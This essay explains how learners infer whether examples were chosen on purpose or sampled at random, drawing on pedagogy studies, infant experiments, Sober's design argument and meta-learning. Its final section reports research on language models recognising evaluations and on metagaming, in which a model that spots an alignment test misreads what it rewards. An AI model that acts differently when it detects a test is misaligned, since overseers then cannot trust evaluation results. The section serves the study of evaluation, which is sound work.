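If the program instead picks from all 1,000 sums and then labels each as belonging to the topic or not, every example has a probability of 1/1,000 under both topics. The same three sums then give no evidence for either topic. She would have to see a sum such as 14 + 25, which only the broad topic includes, so its label would rule out one of them.

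In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) call picking examples from the category *strong sampling* and picking them independently of it *weak sampling*. People respond to this difference. In a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, described in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, learners tended to generalise differently from the same examples depending on whether the person providing them knew what the word meant.

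### Examples chosen to teach

A helpful teacher does more than pick from the right topic. She prefers examples that lead the learner to the right answer, and a learner who knows this can infer more from each one. Shafto and colleagues express the two sides as a pair of equations, where $h$ is the topic and $d$ the example:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

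The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers helpful examples. When $\alpha$ is zero, she picks at random among the examples that fit the topic. The two equations depend on each other, so one way to solve them is to start with random choice and apply them in turn until nothing changes. Different starting points can lead to different solutions.

A small invented case shows what happens. The topic is either carrying or all addition, with equal priors, and half of all addition sums involve carrying. The pupil sees one carrying sum. With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation goes like this:

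| Rounds of reasoning about each other | Chance of a carrying sum if the topic is all addition | Pupil's probability that the topic is carrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a pupil sees a sum that requires carrying and believes a teacher chose it. A teacher whose topic was all addition would rather show a sum without carrying, since that would rule out the narrower topic. The pupil therefore becomes certain that the topic is carrying. But if the source is actually a program that picks at random from all addition, it will show a carrying sum half the time, and each time the pupil will draw the wrong conclusion.

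Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates with a game about a rectangle hidden on a board. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, choosing points that the computer then marked as inside or outside the rectangle. When they chose two points, they strongly preferred the corners for inside points, with an area-adjusted proportion of 0.87 in the corners and 0.13 elsewhere. They put nearly all their outside points close to the boundary.

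Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with inside points in the corners. Those who had picked the points themselves showed no significant tendency to do so. The experimenters had generated the supposed teacher's points from a few patterns. The students reasoned well about a helpful source because the instructions told them they had one, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have detected one without being told.

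Examples may sometimes reveal that a teacher chose them. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught rules about strings of characters by giving strings that did or didn't match. The examples came in clusters, unlike independent draws from one distribution, and their order mattered. A tutor might similarly follow 27 + 15 with 27 + 12, which differs by one digit and needs no carrying. A sampler would rarely produce many such pairs, but a program that changes one digit at a time could.

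### What children infer from a sample

In the studies of children, participants had to work out for themselves how someone had selected the objects. In Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, children watched somebody take five toys of one kind from a box. *The Child as Econometrician* describes the design used with three- and four-year-olds. A squirrel puppet looked into a box in which 100%, 50% or 18% of the toys were red discs, and took out five red discs. The children then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked, and repeated the task with other objects.

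The children chose the target toy an average of 0.96 times out of two when the box held nothing else, 1.29 times when it made up half the contents, and 1.67 times when it made up 18%. Guessing would give 0.67. Five blind draws from a large box would all produce red discs about once in 32 tries in the 50% condition and once in 5,300 in the 18% condition. The children chose the target toy more often when random draws were less likely to produce five red discs.

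In a second experiment, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*, toddlers watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box in which that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult played happily with them in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind of toy was scarce.

*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) tested whether infants averaging 15 months old also take selection into account. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow ones and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

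In their model, either all the balls squeak or only the blue ones do, and the experimenter picks either from the squeaky balls or from the whole box. Let $\beta$ be the share of blue balls, $n$ the number she takes, and $\alpha$ the prior probability that she picks only squeaky ones (a different $\alpha$ from the teacher's). If all balls squeak, both ways of picking produce $n$ blue balls with probability $\beta^n$. If only blue balls squeak, picking squeaky ones is certain to produce blue. The likelihood ratio in favour of all balls squeaking is therefore

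$$L = \frac{\beta^n}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta^n}.$$

The table uses $\alpha = 0.5$ where her actions gave no clue to how she was picking the balls, 0 where she shook them out, and 1 where she searched for each ball and smiled on finding it.

| Box and sample | $L$ | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly blue, three balls | 0.59 | 80% |
| Mostly yellow, one ball | 0.40 | 82% |
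| Mostly yellow, two balls | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mostly yellow, three balls | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| Mostly yellow, three balls shaken out | 1.00 | 76% |
| Mostly blue, three balls picked with obvious care | 0.42 | 73% |

The most informative comparison is between taking three balls out by hand and shaking them out. The infants saw the same sample from the same box, but more than twice as many expected the yellow ball to squeak when the sample had fallen out by chance as when it had been taken by hand. In another version, the experimenter took one blue ball and squeezed it six times, and 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow one. This ruled out the explanation that infants lose interest after seeing many squeezes.

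The exact percentages are uncertain because each condition had only about 15 infants. The model with $\alpha = 0.5$ closely matched the average number of squeezes across eight conditions (correlation 0.97), but a model in which infants simply assume selective picking did almost as well (0.92). Gweon and colleagues also note that a model in which the experimenter is trying to teach would make qualitatively the same predictions here. Infants can therefore respond to selection without representing a teacher.

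Infants seem to connect some patterns with agents. *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information* cites earlier work in which infants expected a person, not a mechanical claw, to have drawn a non-random sample. The paper's own test, which used non-human agents on a screen, found no such sensitivity at 18 months. Ryerson University's *Informal statistical inference* describes a study by Ma and Xu (2013) in which infants expected an intentional agent to be the cause of regular patterns but not of random ones. This expectation would mislead a pupil whose exercises come from a program, since short mechanical rules produce regular sequences.

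People can also stop assuming that an agent prefers what it selects. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, a figure on a screen picked four objects of a scarce kind, but in one condition it then moved towards the common kind. Children and adults suspended the assumption after a small amount of such counterevidence. They treat it as an assumption about a particular source, which they can revise as they gain experience with that source.

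### How likely is the record if someone chose it?

Suppose a pupil gets ten subtraction problems in a row from a program with five levels. A sampler choosing uniformly among the levels would do this about once in 9.8 million tries, but that alone doesn't show that somebody chose the problems. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same objection to arguments that living things must have a designer. A low probability under chance favours design only if the probability under design is higher, and we can't calculate that probability without assumptions about the designer's aims and abilities.

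An author would probably set ten subtraction problems to drill subtraction, but not to give mixed practice. He would set them to drill the pupil's weakest skill only if that skill was subtraction and he could tell. The pupil therefore needs evidence about the author's aims and abilities that doesn't come from the ten problems themselves. If she decides after seeing them that he wanted exactly these ten, the probability of the problems given his aim rises to 1, but only because she has described the problems she saw as his aim.

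Sober contrasts this with a case where we have the evidence. An election official was supposed to choose at random which party came first on the ballot. If he put his own party first almost every time, we can say how likely that result would be if he chose the order deliberately, because we know which party he supported and that he controlled the order.

Critics reply that Sober's standard would forbid everyday inferences that are clearly sound. Someone who finds a pencil tick beside every third problem in a second-hand book can conclude that a person put them there on purpose, without knowing who or why. The best way to make this precise is to average over the author's possible aims, as in the earlier test of whether anyone chose the right-answer rule for its effects. Suppose only one author in a thousand wants to drill subtraction, and such an author would set these ten problems half the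 time. The average probability of these ten problems is then at least 1/2,000, about 4,900 times their probability under the sampler. The pupil can therefore favour an author over the sampler without knowing this author's aim, but must know that the aim of drilling subtraction isn't too rare.

The reply shows that design can have a likelihood without a known designer, but the comparison also has to include devices that fit the record better than the sampler does. If one undesigned program in a thousand has a fault that leaves it stuck on subtraction, the probability of the record without any purpose is about 1/1,000, and the evidence favours a device by up to two to one. The pupil also needs grounds for the probabilities she assigns to aims and faults. She knows a good deal about what authors of school exercises want, so she can easily meet Sober's demand in that case. For an unfamiliar source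 her figures are guesses, and she should trust the conclusion only if it still holds when she changes them a lot.

### Learners trained on many sources

A program can get its prior from training. In *memory-based meta-learning*, a neural network practises on many sources until it can adapt to a new one without further training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the procedure for prediction:

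1. Draw a source at random from the training mix and let it produce a sequence.
2. Reset the network's memory and have it predict the sequence one item at a time.
3. Adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the total of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to each item that occurred.

Repeating this many times pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction. Several sources could have produced any given history $x_{<t}$, and across all of training, what comes next follows an average over those sources, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies:

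$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \tau, x_{<t}),$$

where $\tau$ ranges over the sources. The prior for each source is its share of the training mix. The result requires a network flexible enough to represent this formula and training that fully converges.

Suppose a network is trained on two kinds of source without being told that there are two. Half are staircases with two tasks, and half are samplers that pick either task with equal probability. The network then sees a new source set a hard task after each of three passes. The probability that this source is a staircase is $1/(1 + 1/8)$, or 8/9, so the network should predict another hard task after the next pass with probability 94%. If only a tenth of the training sources had been staircases, the right prediction would be 74%.

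*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave the theoretical account, in which the network's memory comes to hold the statistics that a Bayesian would need. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this account on prediction tasks and on *bandit* tasks, where the learner chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure, in that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

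Whether such a network would represent a designer depends on what varies in training. The following argument applies the result but isn't a published finding. If all sources come from one fixed distribution, the network has nothing to infer about them. If the sources include both samplers and staircases, it has to track which rule a source follows, but not why it follows that rule. A staircase built for teaching and one built for measuring the pupil's level require the same predictions, so training can't favour a network that distinguishes them.

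To make aims matter, the mix would need sources with different aims, each in several settings that call for different tasks. With twenty aims and twenty settings, one could train a network on 300 of the 400 combinations, using sequences long enough to reveal the aim and changing the setting partway through. A network that had learned 300 separate rules would do badly on the other 100 combinations, while one that tracked the aim and the setting separately could predict what each new source would do. Some sequences should also change what the tasks teach, because designers who care about learning respond to that and promotion rules don't.

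A learner also has trouble when a source is unlike any in its training mix. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain to be. The paper changes the training procedure to produce agents that act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Without such a change, a network trained only on tasks from samplers and staircases would treat a teacher as some mixture of the two.

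### Recognising a test

Language models can often tell whether a task comes from a test or from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to make this judgement about transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated this with twelve models and 746 transcripts, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

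These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. Models also seem to distinguish tests from real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models it examined, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with AUROC above 0.7.

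A model can recognise a test without knowing what the test's author wants, because it needs only some difference between two groups of texts. Li and colleagues found that every model's ratings of how test-like real conversations were depended partly on which company's model had written the replies. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that larger models rely less on format and more on context. Context is a better clue to an author's purpose, but a model can also use it to identify a test without learning what earns a good mark.

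On two sets of test transcripts, one about repairing software and the other about professional work, GPT-5.4 gave a "test" answer more than 89% of the time when asked where the conversation came from, but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind it. It may have taken "motivation" to mean the purpose of the task described, which really was practical. Even so, its answer about the source didn't carry over to its answer about the purpose.

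A model can also recognise a test but get its author's goal wrong. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, gives the example of a test of whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The model may correctly see that someone is testing its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. The post also quotes a finding that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation, Redwood Research. GPT-5 may not always have been mistaken about the author, because the related model studied in the post used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety.

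One could test whether a model has inferred an author's goals by using two exams that look the same, one by an author who marks for correct answers and the other by an author who marks for clear working, with a few marked examples to show the difference. A model that only recognises tests would rate both exams as equally test-like, whereas one that had inferred each author's goal could predict how that author would mark a new answer with clear working and a wrong result.

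Common measures don't distinguish between suspecting a test and reasoning about its purpose. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, gives the same mark to a model that says it is probably in a test and to one that starts to reason about what the test is for. Neither behaviour shows that the model will act on what it has noticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.
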